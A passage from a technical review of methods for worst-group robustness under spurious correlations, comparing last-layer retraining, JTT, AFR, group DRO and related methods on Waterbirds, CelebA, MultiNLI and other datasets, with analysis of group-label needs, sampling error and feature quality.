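Suppose there is a single parameter, the target group's gradient is $-0.5$, the example's gradient is $-0.4$ and $H=2$. The influence is $-0.1$, so adding 0.01 to the example's weight lowers the group's loss by about 0.001. If the example's gradient were $+0.4$, as it might be with a wrong label, the same change would raise the loss. If $H$ were 20, because the other examples constrained the parameter more tightly, the effect would be a tenth as large. An earlier method, MAPLE, omits $H^{-1}$ and so ignores how tightly the other examples constrain each parameter.

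The calculation suits the last layer because the $\ell_2$ penalty guarantees a single best solution and $H$ covers only a few thousand parameters, compared with millions for the whole network. The penalty also ensures that changing the weights changes the fitted layer.

DFR must fit the whole last layer on its group-labelled examples, whereas GSR can fit it on a larger set and use the labelled examples only to adjust that set's sample weights. Averaged over the datasets tested, GSR's worst-group accuracy was 1.0 point higher than that of the best earlier method with the same number of group labels. That is a small gain for repeated refitting and reweighting, and on CelebA alone a one-point difference would be within the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 180 blond men.

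## How many group labels are needed for tuning

JTT, AFR and SELF need group labels only for tuning, to choose the settings with the highest validation WGA. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) also uses WGA to choose the best checkpoint for every method it compares, including methods that otherwise need no group labels.

### Tuning for average accuracy

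Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, once for WGA on the validation set and once for average accuracy. These are the resulting worst-group test accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for WGA | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for WGA | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
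| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Tuning JTT for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy (WGA) lowers its WGA by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. When tuned this way, all three methods have lower WGA than ERM, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The comparison somewhat favors ERM, because Liu and colleagues tuned it for WGA.

Tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and longer training. Both let JTT's first model fit more of its training data, which leaves fewer errors to upweight. Using the shortcut also raises average accuracy. On CelebA, the JTT model with 81.1% WGA has an average accuracy 7.6 points below ERM's, so tuning for average accuracy would tend to reject it.

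### Very small validation sets

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT for WGA on smaller validation sets. The counts of the rarest group below are what random sampling would give:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds on land | WGA, Waterbirds | Blond men | WGA, CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 133 | 86.7% | 182 | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 27 | 84.0% | 36 | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 13 | 86.9% | 18 | 81.1% |
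| 1/20 | 7 | 76.0% | 9 | 82.2% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy does not drop much when it is tuned with 119 group-labelled images on Waterbirds or 993 on CelebA. With about 60 on Waterbirds, it falls to 76.0%. The paper's caption places this drop on CelebA, but the reported figures show it on Waterbirds. The CelebA accuracy is 81.1% in three cases, which suggests that the search selected the same settings each time.

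A few examples can be enough because bad settings are much worse than good ones. Suppose two CelebA models have true accuracies of 81.1% and 40.6% on blond men. If their errors are independent, the worse model looks better on nine blond men only about 3% of the time. For Waterbirds models with accuracies of 86.7% and 62.5%, the chance is about 7% with 13 waterbirds on land and 15% with seven. Sets this small can rule out a very bad setting but cannot distinguish between two good ones.

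Qiu and colleagues compared AFR and DFR with few group labels. AFR used the labels for tuning, while DFR used them to fit the last layer. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation set, or about five images, AFR achieved nearly its full gain over ERM, but DFR overfitted and did worse than ERM. AFR was clearly ahead on three of four datasets when labels were scarce, but DFR overtook it on CelebA as the number of labels grew.

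Five random images from that validation set have only about an 11% chance of including all four groups, so they give a poor estimate of WGA. AFR succeeded with them mostly because nearly every setting in the search worked. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues searched 33 values of $\gamma$ from 4 to 20 with five penalty strengths, and AFR without a penalty clearly beat ERM at every $\gamma$ they tested from 0 to 30.

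The search range itself carries information, however. It ran from 1 to 3 on CelebA and from 100 to 100,000 on MultiNLI, so the ranges for these three datasets do not even overlap. Someone with a new dataset would not know where to look. Qiu and colleagues also ran AFR for 100 steps at fixed values of $\gamma$, with no penalty and no tuning:

| $\gamma$ | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA |
|---:|---:|---:|
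| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |
| Tuned | 90.4% | 82.0% |

Seven of the eight untuned results beat ordinary ERM, but the best $\gamma$ for CelebA works poorly on Waterbirds. At $\gamma=4$ and $\gamma=8$, the CelebA scores are below the 73.7% that LaBonte and colleagues got from class-balanced retraining at fixed settings, though they used different held-out data.

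LaBonte and colleagues tested SELF with 1% of the group labels, or 6 images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. They report that SELF kept more of its accuracy than DFR did with the same number of labels. About 40% of the time, a random sample of 99 CelebA faces contains no blond men, and worst-group accuracy then covers only the other three groups.

Both comparisons put DFR at a disadvantage, because the other methods can fit the last layer on hundreds of examples that have class labels but no group labels, while DFR had only the handful with group labels. When group labels are this scarce, class-balanced retraining on all the held-out examples would be a fairer method to compare with the others.

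### The sampling error of worst-group accuracy

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $n_g$ examples of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}$$

For the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set and an accuracy of 88%, this is $\sqrt{0.88\times0.12/180}\approx0.024$, or 2.4 points. A 95% interval runs from about 83% to 93%. The table gives the same calculation for the smallest test group in each dataset, and for that group in half of the validation set, which is what SELF uses for tuning:

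| Dataset | Assumed accuracy | Test examples | SE, test | Examples in half the validation set | SE, validation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 90% | 642 | 1.2 | 66 | 3.7 |
| CelebA | 88% | 180 | 2.4 | 91 | 3.4 |
| MultiNLI | 75% | 886 | 1.5 | 306 | 2.5 |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | 80% | 6,455 | 0.5 | 1,055 | 1.2 |

Training a model several times does not remove this error, because every run is tested on the same examples. AFR's standard deviation of 0.5 points on CelebA reflects differences between training runs, not the uncertainty from having only 180 blond men.

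Two methods tested on the same men share some of this error, so the gap between their scores can be estimated more precisely than either score. Suppose one method classifies 158 men correctly and another 153, a gap of 2.8 points. If only the first method classifies ten of the men correctly and only the second classifies five others correctly, the gap has a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 points for separate test sets. Even with a shared test set, these results do not show which method is better.

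Choosing among many settings also makes the best validation score too optimistic to report as a result. SELF's early-stop version tries three selection sizes, three learning rates and three checkpoints, or 27 combinations. If all 27 were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score on 91 blond men would overstate the true accuracy by about two standard errors, or 7 points. The real overstatement is smaller because the settings are scored on the same men, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, it would be about 3.4 points.

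The choice is also unreliable when settings are close. If two settings have true accuracies of 88% and 85%, the worse one would score higher on 91 men 28% of the time if the two settings' errors are independent, and 12% of the time if they have that correlation.

More groups make tuning harder, because WGA is the minimum accuracy over groups and any small group can lower it by chance. Qiu and colleagues expect the number of labels needed to rise with the number of groups. When they tuned AFR on CivilComments, they merged all the religions into one attribute because this gave more stable results.

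Precision depends on the size of the smallest group, so it matters which examples annotators label. Finding 100 blond men in CelebA takes about 10,900 gender labels if annotators label a random sample of faces, but about 1,700 if they label only people already marked as blond, 6% of whom are men. The other groups need only modest separate samples.

### Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy

Someone with no group labels can still measure accuracy on each class and select the model whose worst class does best. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested this in a benchmark of 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, for which they trained over 10,000 models. In one experiment, they used several criteria to decide when to stop training and measured how much WGA each lost compared with the best possible stopping point:

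| Selection criterion | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average over six datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −3.2 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −3.5 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −13.7 | −30.9 | −15.0 |

When Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose the other settings, the average drop was still under two points compared with using group labels for validation.

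Worst-class accuracy reflects worst-group accuracy only indirectly, because a class's accuracy is an average over its groups, weighted by size. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so a 40-point change in their accuracy changes the class's accuracy by only 2.4 points. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy probably works on CelebA because it favours models that predict the rarer class, blond, often enough, which also helps blond men. It should be less useful on MultiNLI, where the classes are equal in size and entailments with a negation make up 2% of their class.

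Some methods still failed even though the average loss was small. Without any group labels, JTT had a lower WGA than ERM on both CelebA (48.3% versus 57.6%) and CivilComments (51.0% versus 63.2%). Yang and colleagues tried only 16 random settings per algorithm, so JTT may also have done poorly because the search was too short.

Ghaznavi and colleagues replaced the missing groups with inferred ones. Their procedure takes a trained model's predictions and splits the validation data in two so that the relation between predictions and labels differs strongly between the halves. It then divides each half by class and selects settings by the lowest accuracy over the resulting sets. They used this to tune the method that refits the last layer on the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples:

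| Groups used for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True groups | 89.4% | 84.6% | 83.5% |
| Inferred sets | 88.4% | 85.3% | 82.1% |

These differences are within the variation between runs. The procedure works when the split gathers minority examples in one half. On datasets with a strong spurious correlation, the minority's share of a class differed between the halves by an average of 28.7 percentage points. The difference was 0.8 points in the rarer class of CivilComments and less than 2 points in two of the three MultiNLI classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore limit the fully label-free version to datasets with spurious correlations. A user without group labels cannot directly check whether a split has separated the groups.

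### Wrong group labels

A low error rate in the group labels can undo much of the benefit of balancing. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples in two equal classes, and a spurious attribute matches the class in 950 of them. If 5% of the attribute labels are wrong, about 48 majority examples are labeled as minority and about 48 of the 50 true minority examples keep their correct label, so about half of the examples labeled as minority are actually from the majority.

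Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, derive a formula for the true group shares after balancing with noisy labels. For this example it gives:

| Wrong attribute labels | True minority share after balancing |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% |

Stromberg and colleagues prove that when half of the group labels are wrong, balancing the groups by discarding or upweighting examples gives the same WGA as ERM, and that the WGA of both methods declines smoothly to that level as the error rate rises. The proof assumes unlimited data, squared loss and groups with symmetric distributions of the same shape. Wrong labels do not change the mix of groups if the attribute is already evenly split within each class, as it is in the standard Waterbirds validation set, so DFR has some protection there.

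Their alternative, regularized annotation of domains (RAD), fits without the given attribute labels. It trains a linear classifier with a strong $\ell_1$ penalty on the skewed features, so that the classifier relies on the spurious ones, and treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority group. It then trains a second linear classifier with extra weight on those examples. On several datasets, RAD beat methods that rely on group labels once 5% of those labels were wrong.

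Stromberg and colleagues still assume a small, clean, fully labelled set for tuning. Errors in those labels would distort the measured WGA. In the example with 5% wrong labels, a model with 50% accuracy on the minority and 98% on the majority would appear to have 74% accuracy on its worst groups. A 10-point improvement on the minority would look like 5 points, and detecting it would take about four times as many labels as with clean labels.

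### Groups nobody thought to define

Accurate labels do not help if they record the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which group DRO failed because its groups did not correspond to the spurious correlation. Each group still contained many examples that followed the shortcut, so upweighting a group also upweighted those examples. The paper calls that choice of groups somewhat unrealistic and notes that studies of faulty groups have usually examined one kind of fault and one method at a time.

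Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two shortcuts to test this. Each image has a photograph on top, which determines the class, and a red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing below. The type of lower picture matched the class 75% of the time. They gave DFR labels for the type but not for the colour, and varied how often the colour matched the class.

Ghaznavi and colleagues report that, when colour matched the class 95% of the time, balancing only on the type of picture lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy by 34.55% compared with balancing on both attributes. Tuning on the known groups can also miss the problem, because a model that relies on colour can score well on all four of them. Their own method did better when they tuned it on inferred sets, without group labels, than when they tuned it on the known groups, which were labelled only for the type of picture.

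### Using scarce labels for fitting

In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) favour using scarce group labels to fit a model, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, but they train the whole network, not just the last layer. They object that methods such as JTT add settings to tune, and that the second stage fails if the first does.

Their method, Worst-off DRO, extends group DRO to data in which only some examples have group labels. For the rest, it considers all group assignments that keep each group's share close to its estimated value, and trains on the one with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, this loss is at least as high as group DRO's, so reducing it also limits group DRO's loss.

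The estimated shares come from the labelled examples. With $N$ examples in total and $K$ labelled ones, Lokhande and colleagues bound the probability that the true assignment is among those considered:

$$P\ \ge\ 1-2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}-2e^{-2K\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ allows for error in the estimated shares and $\epsilon$ for chance variation in the whole dataset. Reducing the last term to 0.05 with $\delta=0.01$ takes about 18,400 labels, nearly as many as CelebA's whole validation set. The bound is loose for rare groups, and an ordinary binomial calculation gives about 400 labels for estimating a 1% share to within one percentage point. Both calculations assume that labels are missing at random, which may be false if, for instance, people who decline to state their gender or race differ from those who do. A larger $\epsilon$ allows for such differences, but it is one more setting to tune.

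For last-layer methods, whether fitting on group labels works better than only tuning with them depends on how many examples of the rarest group are labeled. When LaBonte and colleagues varied the number of blond men in the CelebA retraining set, WGA rose from 78.2% with 23 blond men to 83.7% with 46. AFR reached 82.0% using the full validation set for tuning. Fitting may therefore give higher WGA than tuning once there are around 40 blond men, which would require labeling about 4,400 randomly chosen faces. This is a rough estimate, since the experiment balanced the classes but not the groups.

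The same group labels can be used both to retrain the last layer and to tune its regularization penalty, as in DFR, if there are enough of them to choose the penalty reliably. With only a handful of labels from the rarest group, it is safer to use them to check that class-balanced retraining or AFR at moderate settings has not failed badly on that group.

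## Testing whether the frozen features are good enough

Group labels cannot rescue last-layer retraining if the feature extractor has not kept the core feature. The method assumes that some linear layer on top of the frozen features $e(x)$ does well in every group. The best such layer has a worst-group accuracy of

$$A^*(e)=\max_{W,b}\ \min_g\ \Pr\left[f_{W,b}(e(x))=y\mid g\right]$$

where $f_{W,b}$ predicts the class with the highest score. DFR has to estimate this layer from a limited number of examples, so apart from test noise its WGA can only fall short of $A^*$. A high score therefore shows that the features are good enough. A low score is ambiguous, because the features may be weak or the new layer may be a poor fit.

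### The test

1. Fit DFR on a small group-balanced set and measure its WGA on separate test examples.
2. Train a reference network, with the same architecture and pretraining, on data where the spurious attribute is absent or unrelated to the label. Measure its WGA on the same test examples.
3. Refit the reference network's last layer on the balanced set from step 1.
4. Repeat step 1 with half and then a quarter of the balanced set.

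Waterbirds passes this test because DFR reaches 92.9%, compared with 91.9% for a network trained with backgrounds that match the bird only half the time. A reference network trained without the attribute can do badly for another reason, as the one trained on grey backgrounds did, and step 3 partly corrects for that.

If DFR falls well short of the reference, step 3 helps explain why. If the refitted reference also scores badly, even good features fail with this balanced set, so the set is too small or the fitting method is poor. If it scores well, the skewed training data produced weaker features. As a second check, step 4 shows whether WGA is still rising as the balanced set grows. If it is, more balanced data should help.

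Izmailov and colleagues ran an experiment similar to step 3, but changed the pretraining instead of the training data. They trained BERT on MultiNLI twice, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones, and refitted both last layers on balanced validation data. WGA was 73.8% for the first network and 45.4% for the second, where guessing would give 33%. The balanced set was large enough to fit a good layer for the first network, so the second network's low WGA came from its features. Those features did encode the spurious attribute, since a linear layer could detect negation words from them with 94.9% accuracy in its worst group.

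Accuracy on the retraining examples themselves is a useful check only when there are many more examples than features. Low accuracy then suggests weak features.

The two explanations also overlap, because a core feature that varies little compared with the noise may be recoverable from 100,000 examples but not from 500. Whitening the features is one way to look for this, and it takes little compute. It adds no information to the features, so any gain, such as the one on Waterbirds, must come from a better readout. Holstege and colleagues measured how far each classifier relied on high-variance directions. Across the existing correction methods they combined it with, whitening reduced this reliance most for DFR on Waterbirds, where it also raised WGA most.

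### Dominoes: an easy digit above a harder picture

A network can score well after DFR even if it learned the core feature in pretraining rather than from the skewed data. On Waterbirds, much of the information about birds came from ImageNet pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a harder test without pretraining on Dominoes, a family of artificial datasets.

Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half. The bottom half determines the class and shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. The top digit matches the class in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 on each version for 500 epochs, refitted its last layer on group-balanced images, and compared it with a network trained and tested on images with the top half blacked out.

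When the correlation was 95% or 99%, the refitted layer nearly matched the reference on all three datasets. At 100%, every original network had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Refitting still worked well for the handwritten digits and the clothing, but poorly for the cars and trucks.

They also trained a network on the top digits alone and then refitted its last layer on the full images. It reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, although its feature extractor had not been trained on any of those pictures. At total correlation, the ordinary network beat this control only on 7s and 9s, with 99% against 92%. Its good score on clothing is no evidence that it learned anything about clothing, since features for telling 0 from 1 work equally well. On vehicles it did about as well as the control, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. At 95% and 99% correlation,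 the ordinary network beat the control on all three datasets, so it had learned the core feature.

This is probably because the network can fit every training label without using the vehicle if the digit is perfectly reliable. When the digit is wrong in one example out of a hundred, the vehicle helps the network fit those exceptions.

Removing the spurious part of the input is a less reliable test than refitting. If the spurious part is a digit in the top half of the image, blanking it leaves few white pixels there. A 1 also has few white pixels, so a network that relies on the digit may treat the blank as evidence for one class.

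A second experiment used colored digits, with five classes and five colors. The first column gives the share of training images that have their class's usual color:

| Match between color and class | WGA, ERM | WGA, DFR |
|---|---:|---:|
| No correlation | 94.5% | |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

When the correlation is 95% or weaker, refitting recovers almost all of the accuracy. At 99.5%, it falls 14 points short of the network trained without a correlation, so recovery can weaken before the correlation reaches 100%. The original network's WGA is a poor guide to how much refitting can recover, because it is zero in both of the last two rows even though refitting still recovers most of the accuracy there.

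### Do group DRO's features beat those of ERM?

Group DRO trains the whole network for its worst group, so it might be expected to produce better features. On Waterbirds it did not. The full results of Izmailov and colleagues, with early stopping for group DRO, also cover five other datasets:

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
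| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 68.8% | 71.6% | | |

After DFR, the two kinds of network are within two points of each other wherever both are available. Both could still lack the same information, so the small gap does not show that ERM's features are good in absolute terms.

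Both do poorly on the satellite images, where the task is to identify 62 types of building or land use and the groups are five regions of the world. DFR adds about ten points to either network, but some of the gain may come from adapting to newer images, because the validation and test images are from later years than the training images. Izmailov and colleagues give this adaptation as the reason DFR improves group DRO here.

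The X-ray task is to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the sick patients already have a chest drain to treat it, and the networks use the drain as a shortcut. The dataset has no known images of healthy patients with a drain, so DFR cannot balance the groups. Izmailov and colleagues instead refitted the last layer on all the validation images. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, separately for sick patients with and without a drain, and took the lower value. Class-balanced training alone raised this value from 68.8% to 71.3%, almost as much as refitting did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the X-ray features are good enough.

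### Architecture, pretraining and regularization

Changing the network made a bigger difference than changing the training objective. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite and X-ray datasets. The best results after DFR came from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. It reached 97.2% on Waterbirds, 92.2% on CelebA and 50.6% on the satellite images, compared with 91.1%, 89.4% and 41.6% for ResNet-50. Izmailov and colleagues found no consistent difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

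On every dataset except the X-rays, WGA after DFR rose nearly linearly with the network's average accuracy before DFR. WGA before DFR was a weaker predictor, since many Waterbirds networks scored around 20% whatever their average accuracy. Someone choosing between feature extractors can therefore shortlist them by average accuracy, which needs no group labels.

Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning once pretraining is this extensive, because the larger ImageNet includes many of the same kinds of bird. With DFR, one ConvNeXt reached 94.0% without training its features on Waterbirds and 94.3% after training them. CelebA is more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.1% on CelebA with ResNet-50's original ImageNet features, 85.0% after training on it from random weights, and 88.3% after training on it from the ImageNet weights. ERM can therefore learn a core feature from skewed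 data without pretraining, given enough images.

For language, Izmailov and colleagues compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of DeBERTa, a later model. The last two columns show WGA on MultiNLI after DFR, with and without first training the network on MultiNLI:

| Model | Average accuracy | WGA before DFR | WGA after DFR | DFR without MultiNLI training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT-Base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 37.4% |
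| BERT-Large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 76.6% | 34.4% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 58.5% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 61.8% |

Replacing BERT-Base with DeBERTa-Base raises worst-group accuracy by 14 points before any correction, while refitting BERT-Base's last layer raises it by 8. Unlike on Waterbirds, the pretrained features alone are far from sufficient on this task. BERT's features perform barely better than guessing until the network trains on sentence pairs.

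Strong regularization, which group DRO needs on the image datasets, did little to improve the features. On CelebA, the network trained with no weight decay (an $\ell_2$-type penalty) had the lowest WGA before DFR and the highest after it. Some weight decay clearly helped the features only on the satellite images. Too much weight decay destroys the features. On MultiNLI, WGA after DFR was 74.6% at a weight decay of 1, 39.9% at 10 and 3.2% at 100.

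Training for longer than five epochs made little difference, but data augmentation could do harm. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered WGA after DFR on the satellite images from 42% to 30%, perhaps because blending obscures their fine detail.

### Large pretrained vision models

Pretrained models have since become much larger. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learned from images without labels. The smallest model has 21 million parameters and the largest 1.1 billion. Spawrious consists of synthetic pictures of dogs with misleading backgrounds, and MetaShift consists of photographs sorted by what appears alongside the animal. The scores are worst-group accuracies, except for worst-class accuracy in the last row:

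| Dataset | Small, no correction | Small, DFR | Small, cropping and DFR | Largest, no correction | Largest, DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 90.4% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 74.9% | 88.8% | 77.7% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 49.9% | 64.6% | 52.4% | 73.9% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0% | 54.5% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
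| MetaShift, eight animals | 63.2% | 72.0% | 72.9% | 75.9% | 76.6% |

After DFR, the larger model scores 5 to 24 points higher than the smaller one on all five datasets, but even the largest model stays below 77% on three of them. On cats and dogs, DFR is slightly worse than no correction, probably because the test photographs show contexts that are missing from the training data, and balancing known contexts does not guarantee accuracy on new ones.

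Rammohan and colleagues used a small model's attention map, which shows the parts of an image that most influence its output, to crop images to the main object. Computing features from the crops raised the model's WGA after DFR by 13 to 15 points on three datasets, without changing the model's weights. The model could therefore extract useful information about the animal, but that information was not easy to recover from its feature vector for a whole image. The crops also enlarge the animal, so part of the gain may come from extra detail.

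### When the core feature is noisy

*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) provides the clearest evidence of lost information. It argues that ERM learns the core feature well only if that feature predicts the training labels more reliably than the spurious feature does.

Their model is a regression in which the label is $y=u+\varepsilon_c$, where $u$ is the core signal and $\varepsilon_c$ is noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. In training, the spurious feature is $s=y+\varepsilon_s$, with noise variance $\sigma_s^2$. At test time it is only noise, $s=\varepsilon_s$. The best prediction on the training data is

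$$\alpha u+(1-\alpha)s,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

so the noisier feature gets less weight. Suppose the network has learned just this one combination as its only feature. A new last layer can rescale it but cannot separate $u$ from $s$.

Let $u$ have variance 1. With $\sigma_c^2=0.1$ and $\sigma_s^2=0.4$, $\alpha$ is 0.8, and the mean squared error after the best rescaling is 0.124, close to the minimum of 0.1. With the two noise levels swapped, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the error is 1.015, against a minimum of 0.4, because the core signal is so faint that amplifying it also amplifies the spurious noise. Real networks have many features, but Ye and colleagues prove similar results for a two-layer linear network with several. When the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after long training is at most about $1+\sigma_c^2/\sigma_s^2$ times the minimum.

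They tested the idea on Waterbirds by flipping labels in both the training and the retraining data while keeping the test labels correct. The background disagreed with the training label 5% of the time throughout. The table shows accuracy after refitting the last layer on three sets of features. The scores use two groups, one for each background, so they can't be compared with the usual four-group WGA.

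| Flipped labels | Network trained on Waterbirds | Pretrained features only | Half of each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| 2% | 93.6% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| 8% | 88.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

Training on Waterbirds stops helping when between 4% and 6% of labels are flipped, which matches the theory. Wrong retraining labels cannot explain the decline, because the pretrained features were tested with the same wrong labels and lost no accuracy. Training on the task had made the bird harder to recover from the features. JTT's features did even worse, with 78.6% accuracy when 10% of labels were flipped, as expected of a method that upweights mislabelled examples.

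Flipped labels could also damage a network that has no shortcut available, because the network memorizes them. An experiment on Dominoes makes this less likely to explain the whole effect. Ye and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and varied the noise in the picture and in the digit separately. With the picture noise fixed, training did more harm when the digit was more reliable. The effect of training on accuracy after refitting ranged from a gain of 6.7% to a loss of 12%.

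Freeze then Train, the remedy in the last column of the table, keeps a compressed set of the pretrained features and trains a second copy of the network alongside them. The last layer can then use both, but the model is twice the size.

### Features that respond to both the object and the shortcut

Le and colleagues found spurious features that survive DFR in a task of telling malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images include a colored patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To balance the retraining set, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto 60 malignant images, which gave four groups of 60. The accuracies before and after DFR were:

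| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The reported worst-group improvement, from 64.4% to 85.8%, is for the group on which ERM was worst. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy after DFR is 77.7%, and the worst group is now benign lesions without a patch.

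Activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that raise a score, showed that the refitted layer still responded to patches in some images. Some of the features that DFR kept responded to the lesion when no patch was present, but to the patch when there was one.

The accuracies suggest that the remaining dependence on patches differs from the original shortcut. Accuracy on malignant lesions is 13 points higher with a patch than without, but it should be lower if a patch still counted as evidence for "benign". One possible cause is a fault in the retraining data. Pasted patches occur only on malignant images, so the new layer may have learned to recognize them.

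A linear layer can also recover the core feature from mixed features. Suppose one feature is $z_1=c+s$ and another is $z_2=c-s$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ the spurious one. Their sum, $2c$, contains only the core feature. Retraining fails only if no combination cancels the spurious part, or if canceling it adds too much noise. DFR's $\ell_1$ penalty may also discourage combinations of many features. It set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Le and colleagues leave open whether the features or the logistic regression causes the failure. Their evidence fits a logistic regression that misses information in the features at least as well as it fits features that lack the information.

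### Recovering what average pooling mixes together

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of the mixing in convolutional networks to average pooling. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each recording how strongly a pattern occurs at every location. Average pooling then reduces each map to one number. If a map responds to both the digit at the top of a Dominoes image and the truck at the bottom, the average no longer shows which of them caused the response.

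To measure this, they replace the core part of an image with that of another image and record the change in the output, $E_{\text{core}}$. They do the same with the spurious part to get $E_{\text{spu}}$. The core share is the average of

$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}$$

If swapping the vehicle changes the output by 4 and swapping the digit changes it by 1, the share is 80%. For the outputs of networks on the vehicle version of Dominoes, they found:

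| Model | Core share |
|---|---:|
| Trained without a spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| ERM | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an extra fully connected layer | 83.0% |
| DFR, also retraining the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Attention in place of average pooling | 95.2% |

In the ERM network, whole feature maps responded to both parts, but individual locations within them mostly responded to only one. Chew and Wang replaced the plain average over locations with a weighted one. A small attention module, trained with the last layer on balanced data, computes the weights from each image's feature maps. The core share then matched that of a network trained without the correlation.

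The convolutional layers had therefore kept the information, but the pooled feature vector summarized it poorly. Refitting the last layer cannot fully solve this readout problem. The core share measures sensitivity, not accuracy, so a classifier can be sensitive to the digit and still choose the right class. Dominoes also suits the method unusually well because the digit and the vehicle never overlap, whereas cues to hair color and gender in a portrait may occupy some of the same locations.

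### Using features from every layer

A network may also discard useful information before its last convolutional layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, joined the features from all layers, fitted a linear layer with a penalty that drops whole features, and refitted the classifier on the features that remained. WGA compared with ordinary DFR was:

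| Dataset | DFR | Features from all layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

If earlier layers held much information that the last one had lost, the gains should be larger. The 2.4-point gain on skin lesions is within the variation between runs, and the CelebA result only matches the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with ordinary DFR. Most of the selected features also came from the deeper layers. These results are weak evidence of lost information, and the drop on Waterbirds shows that extra features can hurt when balanced data is scarce.

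### Spurious information that remains in the features

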